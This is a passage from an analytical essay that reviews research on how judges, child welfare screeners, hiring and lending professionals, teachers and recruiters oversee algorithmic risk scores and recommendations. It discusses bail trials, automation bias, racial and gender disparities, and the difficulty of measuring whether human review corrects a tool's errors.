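In the United States, a judge or court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the person can go home until the trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the two main options are a signature bond, which lets the person leave without paying, and cash bail, which requires a deposit with the court first. This choice doesn't fully determine who stays in jail. Some people pay the bail and leave, and others stay in jail despite a signature bond, for example because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

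The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to their judges, is simple by the standards of machine learning. It uses nine inputs, eight about the person's criminal history and one for age, and leaves out race and gender. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent offence. Each jurisdiction then uses its own formula to combine the scores with local policies and resources and recommend release or bail.

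The judge still has to decide whether bail would make a difference, because the scores only estimate what someone would do if released without it. Bail can bring one person to court and have no effect on another with the same score. The judge also has to decide how much risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted and cannot pay, which a prediction cannot determine. The local formula sets a threshold, but it is a general policy, like the bank's cut-off. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, commissioners may use the scores but do not have to follow the recommendations.

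### Predictions by people with no extra information

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen ran an online experiment to test how people use such scores. Mechanical Turk workers read short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each one was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew the actual outcomes. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a statistical model's prediction.

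Participants who saw the model's prediction were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the model. They were also poor at judging their own accuracy or the model's. Seeing the prediction led them to give higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. So even if a tool doesn't use race, people's responses to it can widen a racial gap.

In a second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting the model's prediction and added decisions about loans. Advice again made people more accurate. But however the prediction was presented, people relied on the model no more when it performed well than when it performed badly, and they showed bias in how they used it. They lacked the ability that matters most in review, telling good outputs from bad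 ones.

These results do not show how judges would perform, because the participants were not professionals and predicting risk is only part of deciding about bail. The participants also had little information that the model lacked, so they had few good reasons to overrule it.

### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County and the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School tested the PSA in real hearings. The commissioner and the lawyers on both sides had the scores and the recommendation in only a random half of the hearings.

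*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. It calls the commissioner a judge. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge could not see the recommendation, and in just under 25% when the judge could. In most of these disagreements the tool recommended bail and the judge chose a signature bond.

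In the preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), the judge imposed bail in about 25% of cases without the tool and 26% with it. So the recommendations seem to have affected which people the judge imposed bail on more than how many.

To tell whether these decisions were better, the researchers had to compare two kinds of error. A judge can release someone who is then arrested again, or impose bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The court's records contain only the first error, because nobody sees what a person who got bail would have done without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also arises with refused loan applicants.

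Randomisation offers a way around it. Let u be the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. Let r be the share whom the judge releases and who are then arrested again, and let s be the share whom the judge releases and who are not. The records show both r and s. Unnecessary bail decisions make up the remaining u − s, so the judge's total error rate is

r + u − s.

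Nobody knows u, but random assignment makes it the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other. Suppose that showing the score cut r from 15% to 13% and raised s from 60% to 62%. The total error rate would fall by four percentage points, whatever u is. The method assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. A defence lawyer who saw a high score and warned the client about it would break this assumption, though probably too slightly to matter much.

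Showing the judge the recommendation made almost no difference to the error rate for new arrests, and the change was not statistically significant. The preprint reports the same result for missed court dates and new violent offences. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the tool recommended bail and cases where it recommended release, and found no clear sign that the judge correctly overruled the recommendation more often after seeing it.

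They then asked how the tool would have performed alone. The tool never made the decisions in the trial, so when the judge imposed bail and the tool would not have, they could only calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even so, the tool would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge did. Differences in the other error, releasing someone who is arrested again, were generally not significant. When the researchers gave Llama 3, now an old language model, the same inputs as the PSA, it also imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge.

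Whether the judge or the tool does better depends on how bad each error is. The data favour the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is arrested again. They are inconclusive below that ratio, and don't favour the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The comparison was ambiguous for white people and for women. The tool's poor result may be partly due to where the county set the cut-off for recommending bail.

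Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for when the county should show a judge the tool's recommendation. They found that the judge should see it only when the scores for missing court and for a new arrest are fairly high and the violence flag is on. Following this rule would prevent about one error in every 100 decisions.

### No change in what happened afterwards

The summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), describes the changes in decisions as modest. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, commissioners gave signature bonds in 45% of cases with the tool and 58% without it. Most of the difference was in bail of $500 or less.

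These decisions had no measurable effect on what people did. About 28% were arrested again in the group with the tool, compared with 27% in the group without it. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. (An early analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had seen hints that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.)

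Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have been good at separating high from low risk in Dane County, where people with different scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail itself may also have had little effect on the outcomes the county measured, though it still mattered to people who had to find the money. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. If that is right, even a perfect score and a perfect judge could prevent misconduct by only about that share of people.

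Without waiting for the results, the county announced in a memo that it would print the assessment for all eligible people in custody from January 3, 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The council heard the results four years later.

### The same tool without a hearing

A second trial shows how much the effect of a score depends on who receives it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from paper files, with nobody speaking for the person under arrest. The judges had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal records they chose to look up and, in a random half of cases, the PSA.

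The table compares the judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations in both trials. The figures for Utah cases where judge and tool both favoured bail are the totals minus the other three categories. "Bail" there means any decision or recommendation other than release without payment.

| Judge's decision and tool's recommendation | Dane County, tool hidden | Dane County, tool shown | Utah, tool hidden | Utah, tool shown |
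|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Both bail | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Judge releases, tool recommends bail | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge sets bail, tool recommends release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

In both places the tool moved judges' decisions towards its recommendations by about six percentage points. But in Utah judges were much harsher than the tool, and showing it to them reduced the share of people they set bail for from about 82% to 76%. They still overruled it in 52% of cases, so they weren't rubber-stamping its recommendations, but that doesn't mean they were right to overrule it.

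In half of the cases, judges couldn't see the tool's recommendation. Among the people in those cases whom the tool recommended releasing, 9.8% of those the judge released were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given bail. Perhaps the judges noticed something in the officer's account that the tool's nine inputs leave out. But bail may itself have made another arrest more likely, for instance if someone lost a job while in jail, and these raw rates cannot separate the two explanations.

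Imai and colleagues argue that a good tool would have to compare what a person would do under each decision. They sort people into four groups:

- safe: no new arrest whether or not the judge sets bail;
- preventable: a new arrest after release, but not after bail;
- backlash: a new arrest after bail, but not after release;
- hopeless: a new arrest either way.

A risk score does not distinguish the preventable group from the hopeless group, because people in both would be arrested again if released, but bail does good only in the preventable group. The researchers assigned different levels of harm to bail, new arrests and decisions that turned out to be unnecessary, then compared judges' decisions with and without the PSA. The more harm they assigned to bail, the wider the range of other values for which the tool improved decisions. For some values, the result was unclear. Whether the Utah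 tool helped therefore depends partly on how harmful one thinks bail is.

The effects in both trials seem typical in size. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call screener listens to the allegation, looks at what the county knows about the family, and decides whether someone should investigate. Since 2016 the screener has also had a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses the county's administrative records, including earlier contact with child welfare services, to estimate how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home. It does not assess what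 the caller says, so the screener and a supervisor have to consider the allegation alongside the score.

Removal is also an imperfect measure of danger. Officials decide whether to remove a child, so the tool learns partly from their past decisions. It may give a high score to a family that officials have watched closely and a low score to a dangerous family they hardly know.

Eubanks (2017), in *Automating Inequality*, described hotline screeners who were tempted to adjust their own estimates of risk to match the tool's. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, tested how much the tool's scores influenced screeners. A technical fault had given the tool wrong inputs in some cases, so screeners saw incorrect scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared both sets of scores with the screeners' decisions.

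Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. For example, if two calls both showed a score of 18 but one should have shown 8, screeners would be less likely to investigate the call with the wrong score. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they had not been ignoring it.

This is better evidence of useful oversight than an override rate, because the screeners' disagreement was concentrated in cases where the tool had made an error. But miscalculated scores may be easier to catch than other errors. A screener who sees a low score for a family with a long and worrying history has an obvious reason to doubt it. If the tool uses the right records and still makes a bad prediction, the screener may see nothing odd.

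### Screeners and racial disparity

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, combined four years of the county's decisions with interviews of its screeners. They calculated that the tool alone would have sent Black children for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than for white children. With screeners making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they thought the tool got wrong.

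County officials told the Associated Press in 2022 that this comparison was hypothetical, since social workers can always overrule the tool. The county had never proposed to let the tool decide alone. The tool produces a score from 1 to 20, so the gap for "the tool alone" also depends on the cut-off someone chooses. Still, the comparison is a reasonable way to find out what the screeners contribute, provided that readers don't mistake it for a description of the county's policy.

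The comparison also leaves out screeners working without the tool, so the figures of 20 and 9 can't show whether the tool helped. If those screeners would have had a gap of 5 points, the tool widened the gap and its users only partly corrected for it. If the gap would have been 15, screeners using the tool did better than either the tool or screeners alone.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily better for children. An investigation can protect a child but can also frighten a family that has done nothing wrong. Screeners investigated fewer of the Black children whom the tool scored highly, and whether they were right to do so depends on how many of those children were in danger. Cheng and colleagues found mixed results on accuracy, which is hard to measure because the county learns much less about families it doesn't investigate.

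A randomised trial in Colorado avoids some of these difficulties. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child welfare teams a similar tool for some reports and not for others. Children whose reports came with the tool later had fewer hospital visits for injuries. These visits are a more independent outcome than removal, because a hospital can treat an injured child whether or not the agency investigated. The trial also shows that advice from a score can improve a decision, which neither bail trial clearly showed.

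### The control problem

Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators would have expected the screeners to do worse. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) applied this research to machine learning and described the "control problem", the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to become complacent, depend on it too much or lose confidence in their own view. The problem includes automation bias and affects experts as well as novices, and training does little to reduce it. Adding more supervisors doesn't solve it either, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task.

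A machine can be more dangerous than one with a higher error rate if it is right often enough for people to trust it but still wrong often enough to do harm. Supervisors stay alert when a machine often fails, and they are hardly needed when it almost never does. Zerilli and colleagues therefore advise against using a tool in a high-stakes decision unless it is significantly better than people at that decision, or at the part of it that the tool takes over.

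New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, which handles about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them, planned to divide this work between an automated system and staff. The system would approve simple claims and send the rest to staff, so it could never reject a claim. An equivalent bail tool would release people rated low-risk and leave the others to a judge. In Utah it would have released about two-thirds of people, while judges without the tool released fewer than one in five. The design is harder to justify for bail because a mistaken release can lead to an injury, whereas a mistaken payment costs money.

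Zerilli and colleagues allow exceptions for plainly imperfect tools that use information or methods unavailable to people, and their clearest example is predicting reoffending. They expect judges to stay alert because such tools are visibly fallible. The bail trials fit this expectation, since judges overruled the PSA in about a quarter of cases in Dane County and half in Utah. However, the judges may have done so because they were used to making these decisions themselves. The Dane County judge avoided complacency, but the tool brought none of the benefits that would justify an exception.

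Allegheny County is a harder case for the theory because screeners still noticed errors, even though the tool was reliable enough to change what they did. Zerilli and colleagues had cited Eubanks's account of the same hotline as an example of complacency. Both can be true, since people may drift towards a score in ordinary cases and still reject it when it looks badly wrong. The fault also occurred in the tool's early years, when many screeners would have remembered working without it, whereas Bainbridge was worried about the generation after them.

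The Colorado result suggests that the advice is too strict if it rules out showing a score to a team that also uses other information. What Zerilli and colleagues say about replacing people is better supported. In Dane County, letting the PSA decide would have led to more unnecessary bail.

An agency that wanted to follow the advice would also struggle to find out whether its tool was better than people. In Dane County, this took a randomised trial and a new statistical method, and the answer was still unclear for some groups. The answer depended on how the county weighed unnecessary bail against new arrests.

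### Why people overruled some scores well and others badly

The bail and child welfare studies seem to disagree partly because they addressed different questions. Researchers in Dane County examined whether a judge does better with a score than without one, while those in Allegheny County examined whether screeners could recognise a wrong score. A judge might be good at rejecting bad recommendations and still learn nothing from the good ones. The findings agree more closely on whether a person improves on the score alone. The Dane County judge imposed less unnecessary bail than the tool would have recommended, and the Allegheny County screeners resisted miscalculated scores.

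The most plausible reason these officials did better than Green and Chen's participants is that they had independent information. The screeners had the caller's allegation, and the Dane County judge had a hearing with lawyers on both sides, while the online participants had a short profile. Utah's judges were in between, with a file but no hearing, and they were the harshest. That comparison is only suggestive, because Utah also differed from Dane County in its law, its judges and the people arrested.

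Experience probably helped as well, although the research behind the control problem gives reasons not to rely on it. Screeners who have handled hundreds of families have some idea of what a high-risk record looks like. But the professionals in these studies also had more information than the online participants, so it's unclear how much of their advantage came from experience. Measuring that would require an experiment that gave professionals and novices the same files.

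Time may matter too. Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence that people become more complacent about a machine when other tasks compete for their attention. A screener with a queue of waiting calls may not have time to check the family's records to find out why a score looks wrong, and may accept it instead. None of the bail or child welfare studies varied the time available, so how much it affected their results is a guess.

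Officials also learn from a lopsided set of outcomes. A judge may hear about someone who was released and committed a crime, but never that someone required to post bail would have committed no crime without it. Years of such feedback could make a judge harsher but no more accurate. A child welfare agency learns of some children it failed to protect, but the harm of a needless investigation leaves less of a record.

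Researchers face the same gaps, which is one reason the Allegheny fault was so informative. De-Arteaga and colleagues could identify wrong scores by recalculating them, without knowing what later happened to any child. But because the study lacks those outcomes, it cannot establish that the screeners' decisions made children safer. To learn whether its own staff's decisions make children safer, an agency needs an outcome that is recorded whatever the agency decides, such as injuries treated in hospital.

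## Hiring, lending and grading: professionals checking a faulty machine

The wrong scores in Allegheny County were an accident, but other researchers have deliberately given professionals discriminatory or mistaken advice, varied it at random, and recorded what the professionals did with it. The decisions are artificial, but the researchers know in advance what a good overseer should catch, which is seldom known in a bail court or a child welfare agency.

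### A fair model and a discriminatory one

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, studied hiring and lending in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They examined whether people choosing between applicants correct a discriminatory system, and whether they undermine the advice of a fair one.

The researchers began by recruiting real applicants, because they did not want to deceive anyone with invented ones. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany did two tasks online. In the first, which stood in for a job, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could, and got 61 right on average. In the second, which stood in for a loan, they decided how much they would pay back if someone lent them 100 points and an investment turned these into 300. They could keep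 everything, but on average they chose to repay 108 points.

The researchers trained four models on these results, two for hiring and two for lending. Each predicted whether an applicant would perform in the top 30%, the level that deserved a "yes". The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues had first tried a toolkit that removes bias by giving some training examples more weight than others. It could not correct for gender and nationality bias at the same time, so they left both inputs out. This is a crude way to make a model fair, because other inputs can carry some of the same information. If women in the data earn less than men, a model that favours higher incomes will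 still tend to favour men.

The generic models were right about 91% or 92% of the time, and the fair ones about 85%. These figures may be too high, since the researchers had too little data to set some aside for a final test. But if they are roughly right, the generic models made fewer mistakes, so an organisation that judged its overseers only by the number of errors should have wanted them to follow those models. The generic models were faulty because they penalised people for their gender and nationality, which is illegal in the European Union whether or not it improves predictions.

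### What 1,411 professionals chose

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between two applicants 12 times. Their choices involved real money, with 100 points worth €4.30. An employer earned four points for each sum the chosen applicant solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points, and a lender got back whatever the applicant had decided to repay. Before choosing, participants rated how important each characteristic was to them and which type of applicant they preferred.

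About a third of them then chose without advice, a third had advice from the fair model and a third had advice from the generic one. Those with a model saw an overall grade for each applicant and a plus, minus or equals sign next to each characteristic, so users of the generic model could see when a woman lost points for her gender. The researchers also told these users that the model took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They were free to ignore the model, and they knew more about its flaws than most overseers know about their own systems.

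The results appear in a shorter paper about the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Participants followed the advice only loosely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following whichever model they had, but in practice those with advice earned no more than those without. (The applicants came from the same 528 people whose results had trained the models, so the advice was probably better than it would have been for strangers.)

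Yet the advice changed whom participants chose. Without a model, they favoured women over men with similar profiles, even though 51% of them had said they preferred male applicants. This disadvantage disappeared with the fair model. With the generic model, women were at a disadvantage instead, and participants also discriminated against Italians. The fair model did not reduce nationality bias. German and Italian participants each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

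The advice could reverse a bias even though people ignored it almost half of the time. Suppose a model prefers the man in each of 1,000 pairs of a man and a woman, and people follow it 55% of the time. They choose 550 men and 450 women, so women get 18% fewer places than men despite a high override rate of 45%. Overruling the model at random would produce an even split only if people did it half of the time, which would make their choices equivalent to coin tosses. To remove the bias and still benefit from the advice, participants would have had to overrule the model mainly where gender had decided the grade, and they had been told enough to try this.

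Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Aversion describes how often people took the advice, but the shift against women shows that the advice still influenced them.

### Whether a fair model can sharpen a bias

Participants' own preferences also affected their choices. Those who had said they preferred women chose women more often, with or without a model, and the same was true of those who preferred men, Germans or Italians. The researchers had worried about a worse outcome, that unbiased advice could make discrimination more effective, as the economist T. A. Khan has argued.

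Suppose a woman would do work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and the employer hires a woman only if she seems at least 2 points better. A perfectly accurate and fair model predicts 7 and 6, a gap of 1, so the man gets the job. Without the model, the employer has to guess, and might estimate the woman at 8 and the man at 5. That gap is 3, so she gets the job. If the employer is equally likely to guess the gap 2 points too high or 2 points too low, she gets the job half of the time. The fair model reduces her chance from one half to zero, even though she would do better work than the man.

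In the experiment, preferences influenced choices about equally in all three groups, so there was no sign of this effect. But the test was weak, because an employer can use a model to discriminate more precisely only by relying on its estimates, and these participants mostly didn't. The argument could still apply in a bank whose staff trust their software.

### Loyalty to the employer

When it set up the project, the European Commission wanted to know whether people who discriminate with the help of AI do so deliberately or misjudge how far to trust it. Deliberate discrimination might require restrictions, while mistakes might only require better support. The choices alone don't reveal the reason, since a German banker who picks German applicants may dislike Italians or may believe that Germans repay more. A banker who believes this might change their mind after seeing who repaid.

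The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and held small workshops with them. The interviewees distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society. But they saw their job as representing the employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. If a company's habits and a model's bias favour the same applicants, such an overseer has little reason to object. Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions is then not met, even though nobody intends to harm any applicant.

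Interviewees were happy to let AI analyse data, less happy to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They thought they were better at assessing individual circumstances. That is plausible in a real interview, but in the experiment people saw only six facts about each applicant, the generic models used all six, and most people's choices earned less than following the advice would have. Interviewees also complained that nobody told them how their choices had turned out, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a model. Thirteen people who volunteered to discuss AI with researchers can't represent the two professions, though the complaint about feedback would apply in many offices.

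After further workshops with specialists in fair AI and with policymakers, Gaudeul and colleagues recommended that organisations review decisions to override the model as well as the model itself, and monitor final decisions for bias. Testing only the model would have cleared the fair model and missed the nationality bias that its users added. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the project by the unit that ran it, also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These ideas are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them.

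### A wrong mark out of ten

It is hard to say which of the professionals' individual choices were wrong, but Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave teachers a task with a correct answer. They recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece and showed each one a pupil's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject, with an existing mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct. For about half of the teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Independently of this, they told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and the other half that an algorithm had.

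Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The researchers measured how far it was from the fair one with what they call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

If a teacher sees a harsh 5 and raises it to 7, the gap is |7 − 8| = 1, and if the teacher leaves it at 5, the gap is 3. The bars mean that direction doesn't matter, so a grade of 9 also gives a gap of 1.

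| | Harsh suggestion (fair mark 8) | Lenient suggestion (fair mark 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, "colleague" label | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Average gap, "algorithm" label | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Estimated effect of the algorithm label | +0.30 | −0.11 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

In the harsh case, the two averages differ by 0.20 before adjustment. The estimate of 0.30, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label, comes from a regression that adjusts for where teachers work, what they teach, how leniently they had marked an earlier exercise, and other characteristics. By both measures, teachers left more of an undeserved low mark in place when they thought an algorithm had given it. This is overreliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, and it occurred even though teachers could easily work out the right answer from the list.

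The label had no statistically significant effect in the lenient case. This alone is weak evidence that the label made no difference there, because the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh case. A combined analysis of both cases provides better evidence for the contrast, since it found that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

The label also accounts for only a small part of the error, because teachers were far from the fair mark whether the 5 was attributed to a colleague or an algorithm. In the harsh case, where the fair mark was 8, they raised a colleague's 5 to about 6.6 on average (a gap of 1.38) and an algorithm's 5 to about 6.4 (a gap of 1.58), if no teacher overshot. Goulas and colleagues attribute the shortfall under both labels mostly to anchoring on the suggested mark. In the lenient case, some teachers may also have been reluctant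 to give anyone a 2. No group marked the same work without a suggestion, so the study can't separate this reluctance from anchoring. Kindness can't explain the harsh case, though, because a kind teacher would have given the 8.

Replacing the algorithm's first mark with a colleague's would therefore solve only a small part of the problem. Asking teachers to give their own mark before they see any other seems more promising, though this experiment did not test that.

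### Why teachers left the harsh mark alone

After marking, teachers rated the colleague or algorithm on five qualities: ability, good intentions, fairness, responsibility, and whether they understood its reasons. Goulas and colleagues used the ratings in a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into paths. They estimated how much the label changed a rating and how strongly that rating was associated with a larger gap, then multiplied the two. In the harsh case, the path through perceived ability accounted for 0.22 points (73% of the label's effect) and the path through responsibility for 0.14 points (47%). The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each quality separately and the ratings overlap heavily. The researchers suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence and so let a strict algorithm's mark stand. In the lenient case, lower ratings of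 the algorithm on all five qualities were associated with firmer corrections.

This explanation is less secure than the main result. The researchers assigned the label at random but could not assign the ratings, which teachers gave only after entering a mark. Someone who has just left a 5 in place may well decide that whoever gave it was competent. The paper is also inconsistent about how the label affected the ratings. According to one passage, teachers rated algorithms as less able than colleagues in both cases, but according to another, they rated algorithms as more able in the harsh case. The explanation requires the second to be true. A better test would be to give teachers different information about an algorithm's track record and see whether this changed how they marked.

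The effect of the label in the harsh case was clearest among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who considered themselves good with technology (0.49). Among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and not significant. The confidence intervals of some of these groups overlap, and an effect that is significant in one group but not in another may be the same size in both, so the results don't establish that people who are confident with technology make poor overseers. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons for the same reason.

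The teachers were not particularly keen on algorithmic marking either, so people can evidently defer to a machine's mark without approving of machine marking. Almost half used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, but on a scale from −5 to 5, the teachers rated their willingness to let it mark at −1.0 on average and the ethical acceptability of AI marking at −1.3.

Some of the teachers' comments describe a kind of judgement that a mark out of ten leaves out. One asked whether AI could take account of a pupil's illness or of lessons missed because the teacher was away. Another wrote about a girl from Egypt whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. The pupils in the experiment had no such histories. If they had, a teacher might have had good reason to depart from the fair mark, and the study would have counted that departure as an error.

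The experiment also couldn't show how often teachers spoil correct marks (f in the arithmetic of review), because every suggested mark was wrong. It measured only how well they correct errors (c). Each teacher saw one exercise, so the study can't establish whether they would have become more careful or more careless over a pile of fifty. The stakes were low. The survey took about seven minutes, no pupil received the mark, and the teachers' only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity.

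### Recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal

For each vacancy, recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people. Since 2023, an algorithm has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they may check or skip. The company hides names, photos and gender from recruiters. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026).

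Kaya and Bogers divide the share of women in the database whom recruiters contact by the share of men. A result of 1 means women and men have the same chance of being contacted. If the database holds equal numbers of each, 0.8 means recruiters contact eight women for every ten men. To see what the algorithm would have done alone, Kaya and Bogers took as many candidates from the top of its list as the recruiter contacted for that vacancy.

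| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance of contact relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone (hypothetical) | 0.70 |
| Recruiter who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiter who checked the list, all contacts | 0.85 |
| … contacts from the list | 0.79 |
| … contacts from later searches | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiter and algorithm together are "more than the sum of its parts". If so, this would be a rare case of synergy. But recruiters decided for themselves when to check the list, often according to how hard a vacancy seemed and which industry it was in. The difference of 0.04 between checking and skipping may come from the vacancies instead of the list. (The paper also gives this difference as 0.063, but that figure matches the later searches alone.)

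The algorithm's own lists offer a way to test this, because they didn't depend on whether recruiters would read them. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters consulted the list and 0.70 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 where they didn't. So the algorithm also put forward relatively more women for the vacancies where recruiters consulted it, with a ratio about 0.03 higher. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that most of the apparent benefit of combining recruiters with the algorithm may come from which vacancies recruiters chose to consult the list for.

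Comparing the algorithm's top candidates with those recruiters contacted from its list is sounder, because both groups concern the same vacancies. The ratio in that comparison rose from 0.71 to 0.79. When recruiters skipped the list, there were also relatively more women among the people they contacted than among those they saw in the search results. Kaya and Bogers think that closer attention to each candidate leads to fairer choices, and that recruiters may be unconsciously seeking variety. Since recruiters can't see gender, it's also possible that those who read carefully give credit for experience the algorithm undervalues. The algorithm learned from how earlier candidates had responded, possibly including responses from a period when recruiters still saw names and photos.

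A ratio below 1 doesn't prove unfairness either, because it compares recruiters' choices with the whole database rather than with the people qualified for each job. Recruiters on a portal with many vacancies for plumbers, for example, will contact more men. But the gap also appeared within occupations. Men were overrepresented in about 85% of the 87 job categories, including childcare, where 64% of the CVs were from women but a woman's chance of being contacted was only 0.73 times a man's. In executive management, a mostly male category, women were overrepresented. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired, so these figures only show who was contacted about a job.

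### One wrong number and an unfair pattern

The studies seem to disagree about human oversight. The Danish recruiters made the algorithm's selection more equal, while the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment shifted towards men under the influence of a discriminatory model. A likely reason is that Jobindex's recruiters could open a CV, read about someone's work and search for other candidates, whereas the professionals had six facts and no way to learn more. This fits the bail and child welfare studies, in which people with information of their own did better. It may also matter that the recruiters could not see gender, so they could not act on an open preference for men or women, though a gap remained.

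An overseer's preferences can introduce bias even when review reduces errors. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 100 men and 100 women, and a recruiter corrects 60 of the errors about men and 40 of those about women. The recruiter has corrected half the errors, the same c of 50% as in the loan example. But the model's errors were split equally between the two groups, and now 60 women and only 40 men are wrongly rejected. An organisation that measured only the total would record a success. It would need to measure c and f separately for each group to detect the bias its overseer introduced.

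The Greek teachers could find the error on a single page, because four correct parts out of five can't be worth 5 out of 10. A person choosing between a man and a woman for a job has nothing comparable to check. The man may have a better interview score and the woman a higher degree, so either choice is defensible. Any bias shows only in the totals across many decisions, as with the loan refusals that differed by ethnic group.

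Twelve choices are too few to show whether someone favours men. Someone who picks the man 55% of the time when the candidates are otherwise equal has a 53% chance of picking more men than women in 12 pairs, while someone with no bias has a 39% chance. Neither could tell from their own record whether they were biased. Detecting a bias of this size four times out of five with a standard statistical test takes nearly 800 such pairs, which is about as many as 65 people judge in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment. Telling each of them to watch out for discrimination would not supply the missing data, and might lead some to overcorrect.

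At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in how evenly they contacted women and men, so the problem may not lie with a few prejudiced people whom a manager could find and retrain. Kaya and Bogers suspect that recruiters differ so little because they all use the same search engine. If that's right, the company would do more by changing the search engine or the algorithm than by retraining individuals. Gaube and colleagues assign this kind of systemic oversight to developers with access to the totals. Such a change might not make recruiting less effective, since candidates responded positively about as often when recruiters had contacted women and men more evenly.

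However, checking for gender bias requires data on gender. In 2021 Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender, so that recruiters could not take it into account. When Kaya and Bogers later wanted to know whether women were being disadvantaged, they had to guess the gender of more than a third of the people in the database from their first names, and could not classify over a fifth. A company can hide gender from recruiters and still record it for auditors, but if it deletes the data for everyone, it can no longer check for bias.

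## Insurance denials, credit scores and the legal duty to oversee

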